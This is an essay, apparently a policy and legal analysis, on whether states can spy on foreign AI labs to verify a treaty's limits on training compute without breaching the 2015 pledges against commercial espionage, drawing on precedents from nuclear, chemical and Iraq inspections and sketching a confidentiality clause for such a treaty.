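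Workload records are much more useful to a competitor than a chip count. Processing one token for a customer takes about two operations per parameter. If the records show 10²⁵ operations for customers in a month, and a competitor guesses that the lab's model has 100 billion parameters, it can estimate that the lab processed about 50 trillion tokens. At an average price of a dollar per million tokens, that is $50 million in sales. The competitor can also use the records to learn how many experiments the lab abandoned and when it started training its next product.

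The agency may also be unable to tell from the records whether a job was training. Labs now train models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, so a job that looks like serving customers can be part of training. Scher and colleagues list the growing use of computing power to generate answers as one trend that could weaken a treaty based on training compute. A lab could also cheat by mislabeling its jobs.

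If the agency distrusts the workload records, it can check the training code for the number of parameters and training tokens. Suppose the code describes a model with 100 billion parameters and a run of 17 trillion tokens. Six times their product is about 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total from the chips and makes the story about customers very hard to believe. If the code gives only 1.5 trillion tokens, the run took 9 × 10²³ operations, just within the limit, and the lab still has to account for the other nine-tenths of its computing.

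The agency may have to read a lot of code to find those two numbers. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only those, so the agency has to understand how the model is built. A competitor who read the same files would learn that the lab chose 170 tokens per parameter, how it selected its training data, and which settings kept the run stable. Labs use a lot of chip time to find these things out. By this stage, each further file is more useful to a competitor than the last, while adding less evidence against the lab.

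An agency that only wants to check the limit therefore has no reason to open the code if the workload records already show a large training run. Executive Order 14086 would in any case require an American agency to consider less intrusive sources first.

### When the evidence is itself the secret

To verify a ban on certain research, the agency cannot stop short of examining a lab's training methods. Under the draft treaty, medium-sized training runs may use only approved methods, and a novel method is evidence that someone has done forbidden research.

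Suppose a lab has permission for a training run of 5 × 10²² operations and has secretly found a method that gets the same result with a third of the operations. Its model would be as capable as one trained without the method on 1.5 × 10²³ operations, but the chip logs would look normal. To prove a violation, the agency has to obtain the method and describe it well enough for experts to see that it isn't on the approved list. A competitor with that description could cut the cost of a $300 million training run to $100 million.

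Chip records may be even less useful for detecting projects that use approaches different from today's deep learning. Scher and colleagues expect such approaches to need far less computing power, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips. An agency looking for such a project might have no evidence except researchers' notes and messages.

If a model performs much better than its training compute would normally allow, the agency could suspect a forbidden method without knowing what it was. But better training data could also explain the performance, and few governments would impose sanctions on such indirect evidence.

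The agency's purpose can be just as honest here as when it checks a compute limit, and if it is, the spying doesn't breach the 2015 understanding. But the agency would struggle to show this to anyone else, because an officer who takes a secret training method has taken something that both a treaty inspector and a commercial thief would want. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking sensitive information, and think the risk is worth taking. The spying state also risks an accusation that it can't easily disprove.

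### Copying the model itself

Copying a model's weights is the hardest step to defend as verification. To check a compute limit, the agency needs at most the number of parameters, which it can read without copying the file. If the treaty forbids the lab from altering an existing model, a short digital fingerprint computed from the file can show whether the model has changed.

The case for copying a model is stronger under a treaty that limits what models can do. The agency might distrust the lab's test results and want to run its own tests. If the lab has released the model, the agency can open an account and ask it questions like any other customer. If the model is unreleased, the agency would have to test it secretly on the lab's chips, where engineers might notice, or take a copy and test it elsewhere.

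An agency might need to copy a model's weights if the treaty limits what models can do, the lab has not released the model, and the agency has good reason to think the lab falsified its tests. Even then, the agency ends up with a working copy of the lab's main product. If it gave that copy to the American army, it would no longer be acting to verify the treaty, but it would not breach the 2015 understanding, because an army isn't a company. Stolen weights are therefore strong evidence that a state wanted more than verification, but weaker evidence that it was stealing for its companies.

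### Mixed motives

The official who approves the break-in may want to enforce the treaty and also hope that American labs stay ahead. The 2015 sentence refers to "the intent" of providing an advantage but doesn't specify whether this must be the only or main intent. China could argue that any wish to help American companies is enough to breach the commitment.

American practice has been more lenient. Rascoff, in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, concludes that the American norm seems compatible with treating the enrichment of certain firms as good for national security. A firm may apparently profit from spying as long as officials describe the purpose in national-security terms. This would excuse almost any spying on AI labs, because both governments already describe leadership in AI as a matter of national power.

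A better answer to the charge of mixed motives is to ask whether the agency would have taken the same files if no American company could have gained from them. A suspected tenfold breach of the limit is enough to explain taking the chip logs but not the lab's price list, so an agency that took both would have a defence only for the logs.

It also matters who asked for the information. Rascoff notes that under the American norm companies may not "task" intelligence agencies to get secrets for them, though the agencies may warn a company about a threat to its business. A break-in is more likely to be for verification if the request came from the officials who monitor the treaty than if it came from an American lab's chief executive. But these requests are secret, and Rascoff says no third party can check whether the United States keeps to its norm. Looking at who made the request would therefore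 help an honest government check its own conduct, but it wouldn't do much to persuade Beijing that the purpose was verification.

### Helping American labs by stopping a Chinese one

If the agency proves a violation and the Beijing lab has to abandon its training run, American labs will face one fewer competing model. At least some US officials will almost certainly have foreseen this benefit before the operation.

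The reply is that American labs benefit when the limit is enforced, but it binds them too, and they learn nothing from the stolen logs. A fisheries inspector who catches one boat exceeding its quota helps every other boat, but the inspection is still not a commercial act. American officials have long accepted such indirect benefits. According to a New York Times report that Rascoff cites, they said the NSA could not pass Airbus's secrets to Boeing, but could eavesdrop on foreign trade negotiators to strengthen the American side, even though American industries would benefit indirectly.

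China has never agreed to that interpretation, and has some reason to distrust it. Rascoff discusses the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who, like the rule's critics in China, thinks the rule serves American interests. An exception for treaty verification would also serve them, because the United States has some of the best hackers in the world. Rascoff replies that the rule has lasted more than 40 years, including periods when the United States would have gained by relaxing it. Stansfield Turner considered relaxing it when he ran the CIA in the late 1970s, but his senior staff talked him out of it. That is a fair point about the past, but it doesn't show whether the rule would hold if a foreign lab were about to overtake the American ones.

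The reply about enforcement works only if the enforcement is even-handed. If the United States broke into Chinese labs while ignoring violations in California, the break-ins would look like help for American companies. The timing of a complaint could also suggest a commercial motive. A government that found a violation in March but didn't complain until the week before the lab launched a product in September would have trouble explaining the delay.

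### What analysts can't forget

Analysts who read a stolen file will still remember it after their agency deletes it, and a useful training method may fit into one sentence. The people best able to understand training code are AI specialists, who could earn far more at a lab than in government. An analyst who joined an American lab two years later might never mention the Chinese code, but would know from it which experiments weren't worth running.

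The wording of the 2015 sentence offers some defence. It uses "knowingly" for supporting someone else's theft, but requires "intent" for the competitive advantage. By contrast, the American Economic Espionage Act covers anyone "intending or knowing" that a theft will benefit a foreign government. Under the 2015 text, a government can foresee that knowledge may leak without intending it to. That defence would weaken if analysts regularly moved from reading stolen code to working for a competitor and the government did nothing about it.

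The danger depends mostly on what the analysts read. Knowing that a lab in Beijing ran 10,000 chips at 40% of their peak doesn't help anyone build a better model, and the figure will be out of date within a year. A training method can stay useful for much longer. The argument is therefore weak against checks on a compute limit and fairly strong against checks on a research ban, unless the agency has strict rules on who reads the files and where they may work afterwards.

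### States with a stake in a lab

China's city governments own shares in some Chinese labs, and other governments might fund or fully own a national AI company. When such a state spies on a foreign lab, it may seem to be stealing for its own business.

Owning shares in a company doesn't by itself prove that a state spies to help that company. The CIA backs a venture capital fund that invests in technology useful to intelligence agencies, as Rascoff mentions, but that doesn't mean everything the CIA collects is intended to help the fund's start-ups. China owns companies in so many industries that, if ownership proved intent, spying on almost any foreign company would break its promise, and it would never have agreed to such a rule.

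It matters more whether the people who receive the intelligence also run the lab. Suppose a ministry supervises a national AI company, appoints its managers and also receives a report on a rival's training code. The information has then reached the company's management with no later transfer for investigators to find. The state could still say that it was verifying a treaty, but outsiders would have no good reason to believe it. The state could convince them only by keeping such reports from the ministry that runs the lab.

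Intelligence officials often explain the American norm by the difficulty of choosing which company to help. Rascoff doubts that this is the whole explanation, since Boeing has no significant American competitor in its main business. His example suggests another reason for concern, because a country with a single leading lab wouldn't have to choose either and could give that lab everything it collected.

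A government laboratory that sells nothing and works only for the army isn't competing commercially, so stealing for it probably falls outside the 2015 commitment. A state could therefore avoid the commitment by fully nationalising its lab, but not by owning half of a commercial one.

### Intent in legal scholarship

Lawyers disagree about whether the intent behind economic espionage matters outside the 2015 texts. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence whom Rascoff quotes, thinks it does. He argues that economic espionage offends existing international norms only when it involves stealing intellectual property for commercial gain, and points out that the WTO's TRIPS agreement refers to "unfair commercial use". If he is right, the American distinction has a basis in international norms, and a state that spied only to verify a treaty would be on the permitted side of it.

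But trade law is a weak foundation for such a rule. In February 2013 Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, proposed using the WTO against Chinese economic espionage. Arms Control Law's *Why the WTO is not an Appropriate Venue* (2013) rejected the idea. Fidler, who had argued that TRIPS mostly doesn't reach a government that hacks servers abroad, added a practical objection. The complaining state would have to prove who was responsible for the theft, and might have to reveal its own intelligence methods to do so. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* suggests a new multilateral treaty on the subject. Its drafters would have to decide whether to exempt spying done to verify a treaty. Under the 2015 texts, whether such spying is exempt depends on each government's account of its own intentions.

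Lotrionte relies instead on the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide for itself. In the 2021 talk, Lotrionte argued that massive theft of intellectual property is coercive if it effectively keeps a country from competing in world markets, but acknowledged that not everyone agrees. The victim could then respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Even on this view, copying one lab's chip logs wouldn't come close to coercion, because China could still compete in world markets.

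The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* draws no legal distinction between economic and other cyber espionage. By that reasoning, the legality of an intrusion doesn't depend on whether its motive is commercial or worthy. The method can make it unlawful, according to the rule that CCDCOE quotes from the manual.

*The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, a reply to a book by the philosopher Cécile Fabre, argues that economic espionage is harder to justify than many other kinds because it harms people who have done nothing to make themselves targets. A lab that breaks a treaty limit has arguably made itself a target, but its servers may also hold the conversations of customers who have not. On this view, the agency should leave those conversations alone even if it has a good reason to enter the network.

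### Why an intrusion outside the pledges may still be unlawful

An intrusion genuinely meant to verify a treaty falls outside the American and G20 wording of 2015, but those texts don't authorise an act merely by not covering it. Buchan (2016), in *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, takes the same strict view of sovereignty as Terry and the African Union, and adds that it makes no difference who owns the computers.

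Buchan's most relevant precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 mines off the coast of Albania damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later Britain sent warships into Albanian waters without permission to sweep the channel and collect the mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain was looking for evidence of a real and deadly violation, much as the American agency would be looking for evidence of a breach, but that purpose didn't excuse the entry.

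A defender of the agency would say that a fleet in someone's territorial waters is far more threatening than a hacker quietly copying a log. The United States took roughly this position in a 2021 statement, reproduced by CCDCOE, which said that remote operations on computers in another country are not unlawful in themselves, most clearly when they have little or no effect there. Buchan replies that the court condemned the unauthorised entry, not any damage it caused. Buchan also rejects the claim that widespread spying has created a customary right to spy, because states can accept or reject a practice only if they can see it, and states caught spying rarely claim a legal right to do it. After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama defended the NSA's work as necessary for national security, not as lawful under international law.

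The location of the American officers may also matter. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, an army unit steals hundreds of terabytes from foreign technology companies with the help of a diplomat and a company insider. CCDCOE concludes that the state is responsible for what the diplomat did in the victim's country, and perhaps for what the insider did, but not for what the army unit did from its own country. By that reasoning, an American hacker in Maryland could lawfully copy the Beijing lab's logs, but a treaty inspector who secretly copied them during a visit would probably violate China's sovereignty.

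The United States would struggle to justify the break-in as a countermeasure against a Chinese breach of the treaty, because the agency is breaking in to find out whether there has been a breach. CCDCOE warns that a state that takes countermeasures on an unfounded belief may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, so the United States would have no excuse if the logs showed no breach. Except in urgent cases, it would also have to announce its countermeasures in advance, which would give the lab time to delete the logs.

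Washington's use of the evidence could raise a separate problem. Buchan thinks a state probably violates the rule against intervention if it uses stolen information to exert influence over the victim state, and the purpose of verification is to make the other side comply. Chatham House takes the narrower view that an attack on a single company, such as a private bank, doesn't affect a state's inherently sovereign functions. The United States would also have a good reply if China had joined the treaty, because the rule protects decisions that a state is free to make, and China would have given up its freedom to allow training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The United States couldn't make this argument about a lab in a country that had never joined.

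Intent could matter again if the lab sued the United States for damages. Foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits over acts of government but not over commercial ones. In a 2018 report quoted by CCDCOE, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling says that economic espionage that violates intellectual property rights should arguably count as commercial. If the lab sued in China, the courts would consider both the nature and the purpose of the act under a 2023 law on foreign state immunity, so an American claim to have been checking a treaty would at least be relevant. If an American lab sued China in the United States over a break-in by a Chinese agency, the court would consider the nature of the act but not its purpose, so a good motive might not help China.

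## Keeping what is learned away from competitors

Outsiders can't know why an official approved a break-in, but they may eventually learn who received the files. If an American agency copies a Beijing lab's training method and a California lab starts using it a year later, few people will believe that the agency was only checking a treaty. A state that wants its stated purpose to be believed therefore has to keep what it learns away from its own companies and give other states a way to check that it does. International inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because nuclear and chemical plants contain many trade secrets.

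### Inspectors and company secrets

In 1972 the IAEA published INFCIRC/153, a model inspection agreement for countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it comes across. The agency may share what it learns only with its board of governors and some of its staff, and only as far as their work requires. The board consists of governments, so some information can still reach other states.

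Other paragraphs limit what the agency learns. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, inspectors have to study the drawings on the country's premises and leave them there. A country can also reject an individual inspector, though repeated refusals go to the board. Under similar rules for AI, an inspector would read training code on a computer inside the lab, and China could turn away someone who had recently worked for OpenAI.

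The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under a 1993 treaty, has stricter rules. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may not record anything they notice by accident that is unrelated to the treaty. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a separate duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date. The OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country.

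If a government alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate promptly. The director-general can discipline an employee responsible for a breach and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity. A commission appointed by the member states considers breaches that involve both a government and the organisation. But the OPCW isn't liable for what its staff disclose, so a company that loses a formula can't get compensation from it.

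The United States partly filled that gap for American companies. Under the U.S. Code section *Civil liability of United States*, they can sue the government if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to taking their property without compensation. The Code also bars entry to people who traffic in American companies' confidential information, and to the officers and controlling shareholders of firms involved in disclosing it. But another section requires the government to disclose information it obtains under the treaty whenever it decides that doing so is in the national interest. An exception that broad would ruin a similar rule for AI, because Washington and Beijing both treat their labs' success as a national interest.

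### The biological weapons talks

Rules like these did not reassure the United States, which on 25 July 2001 rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments had been negotiating it since 1995. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) reproduces the statement by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley. He objected mainly that the inspections wouldn't work, because almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. He also feared that inspections would put companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons at risk.

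Mahley worried that inspections could expose much more than formulas. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment could reveal why it was efficient. Companies could hide things during a visit, but they would have to hide a great deal, and inspectors might still work out what was hidden. A competitor could also arrange a false accusation that the company could disprove only by giving up secrets. An AI lab falsely accused of using a forbidden training method would be in the same position, because the obvious way to clear its name would be to show the method it had really used.

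Company secrets were one cause of the failure, but probably not the decisive one. Some governments wanted to end export controls that the United States and its allies would not give up, so the talks might have collapsed anyway. One delegation wanted to delete the references to company secrets, arguing that only a few advanced countries had any to protect. An AI treaty could not work without the few countries that have AI secrets to protect.

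### The UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies helped UNSCOM and also used it for their own purposes.

At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. American officials blamed Iraq, because the same institutions guarded both its illicit weapons and the regime.

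The United States also ran an operation unrelated to UNSCOM's task. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in it that picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the UN secretary-general and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about it. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that CIA officers on an inspection team might have orchestrated a coup attempt that June, but CBS News reported that he did not prove all his claims.

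These reports are evidence that a state will use access it gained for one purpose to serve another. They concerned coups and bombing, so they aren't evidence that intelligence agencies pass secrets to companies. The radio interceptions are the closer parallel to a break-in at an AI lab, because an agency that copies everything and sorts it later collects far more than it needs to answer the treaty question. It can then say, as the Americans did, that the target had kept its secrets in the same place as the evidence.

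UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, tried to keep spies out. Many of UNSCOM's staff had been on loan from governments that kept paying them. UNMOVIC drew its team from 44 countries, and only 27 of its 270 members were American, according to the Mail & Guardian. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, promised to dismiss anyone involved in spying. Blix (2001) said in *Lecture at the fourth training course for future staff of UNMOVIC* that inspectors do not use espionage themselves and that intelligence should go only from governments to inspectors.

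The Institute for Science and International Security thought Blix's rule was too strict. Inspectors who found a suspicious machine had often asked the country that supplied it for more information, and inspectors who found smuggled chips in a data centre would want to do the same. But even a strict version of the rule would do little about hacking, because an agency that stole a lab's logs and gave them to inspectors would still have its own copy.

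### Access that reassures also exposes

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections would also have exposed how Saddam Hussein protected himself. He lived in the palaces the inspectors wanted to search, and the office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so opening these places to inspectors could have got him killed. American officials mostly took his refusal as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

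Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem has prevented most arms control. Access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's weaknesses. In their model, a state that cheats has a chance λ of succeeding in any period, and if it hasn't yet succeeded, monitoring has a chance τ of catching it. If the states care almost as much about the future as the present, cheating doesn't pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

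Here S is the largest reward for compliance that the other side can offer and then withdraw, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of trying. If S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and cheating has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to catch it at least a third of the time. If the chance is 20%, they need to catch it about 88% of the time. Monitoring therefore needs to be close when cheating can be fast, and a hidden AI cluster could break some proposed limits within days.

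There is also an upper limit on τ, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

Better instruments can make a deal possible. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. But spies outside an AI data centre can't tell what its chips are computing.

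This model applies only partly to hacking. Coe and Vaynman assume that states spy on each other with or without a deal, so what the spies learn isn't a drawback of signing one. The same is true of hacking if the treaty doesn't cover it. But if the treaty protected hackers from interference, the loss of secrets to them would become a drawback of signing, and labs would have good reason to lobby against it. Coe and Vaynman also have military secrets in mind, whereas much of what a lab wants to protect affects only its sales. Training methods matter both militarily and commercially, because armies and companies can use the same ones.

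Daley applies the argument to AI. He calls separating proof of compliance from a lab's other secrets "filterability", and it includes letting the monitored side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relied on the system, a technical body would test how much an opponent could learn by asking it many questions and combining the answers with other data. So far, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks only in six narrow tasks.

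Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools will let governments check compliance with AI rules without exposing firms' secrets. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreement easier. Daley expects this problem to be worse in AI, because a program that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. A lab that fears this will hand over less, so the other side will be less sure of compliance and demand more access, which will make the lab more fearful.

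Daley admits that cooperative safeguards can't bind what national intelligence services infer from other sources, and they are even less use against a break-in.

### What survives when the entry is secret

The nuclear, chemical and biological rules all concern inspectors whom a government has agreed to admit. Many of these rules give the host rights, such as rejecting an inspector, covering equipment or keeping documents on site, which a lab can't use if it doesn't know it is being spied on. The inspectors' duties could still apply to spies, but only as orders that an agency gives its own staff.

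An agency could begin by writing down its purpose before it enters a lab's systems, including which limit it suspects the lab of breaking and which records would settle the matter. Officials would then find it harder to invent a reason after someone discovered training code on their servers. The agency would publish a digital fingerprint of the document in advance, which reveals nothing about the contents. If a dispute arose, it would release the text so the other side could confirm that the document predates the intrusion. A dishonest agency could prepare several contradictory documents and release the most convenient one, so the agency would eventually have to release every document it had fingerprinted.

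Limiting what the agency collects is the most useful safeguard, because nobody can pass on a method the agency never took. The target also has a fair chance of checking whether the agency kept to the limit. If the lab discovers the break-in, its access records may show whether the intruder copied chip logs or training code, unless the intruder altered those records.

Within the government, the analysts who read the files should work apart from economic ministries and from anyone who deals with domestic labs, to prevent casual briefings. A waiting period before analysts can join an AI company would keep them from taking recently learned secrets to a new job. A foreign government can't see who attends which meeting, but it may notice when a former intelligence analyst joins a lab. But separation could make it harder for American security agencies to carry out their current orders to help labs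 protect their data centres, because the staff best able to help may be the ones who understand foreign labs' code.

Deletion protects against later officials with different plans and later AI systems that could get more out of the same files. No outsider can confirm that every copy is gone, because copying takes seconds and leaves no mark on the original. Deletion can also destroy evidence that an agency needs to prove a violation or defend itself. For a compute limit, the agency could keep the few numbers that matter and delete everything else once the dispute is over.

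Audits by an inspector general, a judge or a parliamentary committee can catch officials who disobey, by comparing the list of people who opened each file with the stated purpose. But audits are unlikely to stop a government that wants to help its companies, and a foreign government can see only whether the auditors ever publish criticism. Auditors from a neutral country would be more convincing, but few agencies would show them how their hackers got in.

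Penalties are the easiest safeguard to check on paper, because laws are public. American officials who leak classified files already risk prison, but the laws against leaking generally don't punish disclosures that an official's superiors have approved. A state that wanted to convince other governments would therefore also make it a crime for its companies to accept a foreign lab's secrets from the state itself. Companies have more to lose than spies do, because they have customers abroad and shareholders who can sue. Other governments would still have to judge whether prosecutors meant to enforce such a law.

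### What a treaty clause might say

A treaty could turn some of these safeguards into promises between states. In plain words, a clause might read:

> 1. A party that gathers information by its own means about an AI developer in another country may use it only to judge whether that country is keeping this treaty, and to complain if it is not.
>
> 2. The party may not give this information, or anything it infers from it, to a company that develops or sells AI, or to officials who run, fund or promote such a company.
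>
> 3. If the information reveals a serious danger to the public, the party may warn of the danger, but must give the same warning to the country where it got the information.
>
> 4. A party that suspects a breach may complain to a panel of judges from countries without a frontier lab. The accused party must reply within 30 days and list the offices that received the information. The panel meets in private and publishes only its conclusion.
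>
> 5. Nothing in this clause permits anyone to enter a computer without authorisation.

The second paragraph would separately forbid passing on secrets stolen for another reason, which the 2015 understanding doesn't do. An accuser would then have to show only who received the information, rather than prove what the agency intended when it broke in.

The complaint procedure goes further than the OPCW's, whose commission considers only breaches that involve the organisation itself. The panel would also have to keep the evidence to itself. If it sent everything to both Washington and Beijing, as Article X of the draft treaty would require, it would give the stolen method to the rival government again.

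Governments would dislike answering a complaint, because listing who received the information comes close to admitting that they spied. They could avoid confirming a particular operation by listing the offices that receive any intelligence they may have on foreign labs. Labs would probably care most about the fifth paragraph. Without it, a state could argue that the treaty accepts hacking because it sets rules for hacked information.

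### Two cases

Suppose an American agency enters a Beijing lab to look for forbidden research and finds a training method that needs a third of the usual compute. An official who has read the agency's report then has lunch with a California lab's research director and mentions which approach worked.

Under the 2015 understanding, China would have to show that the United States broke in to help American companies, and an official's careless remark at lunch doesn't show that. Under the sketched clause, the remark is a breach, even though no document changed hands and the agency's purpose was honest. The United States could prosecute the official, but it couldn't make the research director forget the remark. It could perhaps ban the California lab from using the method, though the lab might have been close to finding it anyway.

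The clause also forbids the official from saying only that the Beijing lab is six months behind, because the agency worked that out from the stolen files. Even this much would help a company decide how fast to spend its money. Governments may not accept a rule this strict, since they like to describe their rivals' progress to legislators and the press. An exception for public statements would be reasonable, because everyone, including the Beijing lab, can hear them.

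A harder case is a security agency that uses a stolen method for defence. Suppose the files explain how the lab trained a model to find flaws in software. The agency uses the method to train its own model, which finds and repairs flaws in the computers of hospitals and power stations. The 2015 understanding allows this because no company gains a competitive advantage. The sketched clause forbids it, because under that clause the agency may warn people about particular flaws but may not build anything with the method.

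The agency would object that the treaty was stopping it from protecting hospitals. The objection is strong, and a government would probably break the clause the first time it faced such a choice. But a model that finds flaws can also be used for attacks, and the agency might well hire a private AI lab to build it. The lab's engineers would then know the method and could use it in their commercial products.

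A narrow exception would deal with most of this. The agency could use the method for defence if it did the work with its own staff and computers and gave the repairs to all the software's users, including those in China. It could not bring in a contractor that sells AI. The agency's defensive model might be worse, but the Beijing lab's competitors would not learn how the method worked.

### Whether anyone would believe it

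A sceptic would say that promises from secret services are worthless, because deception is part of their work. A state that denies a break-in can't cite the careful rules its officers followed during it. Most of the safeguards operate inside an agency, where outsiders can't see them. In Iraq, the United States secretly exploited an inspection system that it had helped to create and publicly defended. The record since 2015 isn't encouraging either. Nobody has published a case that traces a stolen file through an agency to a named competitor, perhaps because such transfers are rare, or perhaps because they are hard to detect. An unenforceable clause might even do harm if it led labs to spend less on security.

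But misuse sometimes comes to light. The Washington Post, drawing on American officials, exposed the hidden antennas in Iraq less than three years after they were installed. Edward Snowden was also an insider, and the unknown person who leaked i-Soon's files either was one or had access to one. Passing a secret to a company makes a leak more likely, because more people then know it, including some who may have no security clearance and who change jobs often.

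A rival's product can also reveal a theft. In 2011 engineers from American Superconductor found stolen copies of its control software running in wind turbines built by Sinovel, a Chinese customer. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. But Sinovel had got the software by bribing an employee, and no intelligence service was involved. The software was also easy to recognise because Sinovel had copied the code itself. A training method is much harder to recognise in a finished model, and two labs may find the same method independently because their researchers read the same papers.

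The sceptic is mostly right about a single remark over lunch, which may never come to light. The only reliable protection against it is for the agency never to have copied the method. Regular help would do the most commercial damage, but it would also be harder to hide. An agency that briefed a domestic lab every month would depend on the silence of dozens of people, some of whom might later work for a competitor eager to know why the lab had improved so quickly.
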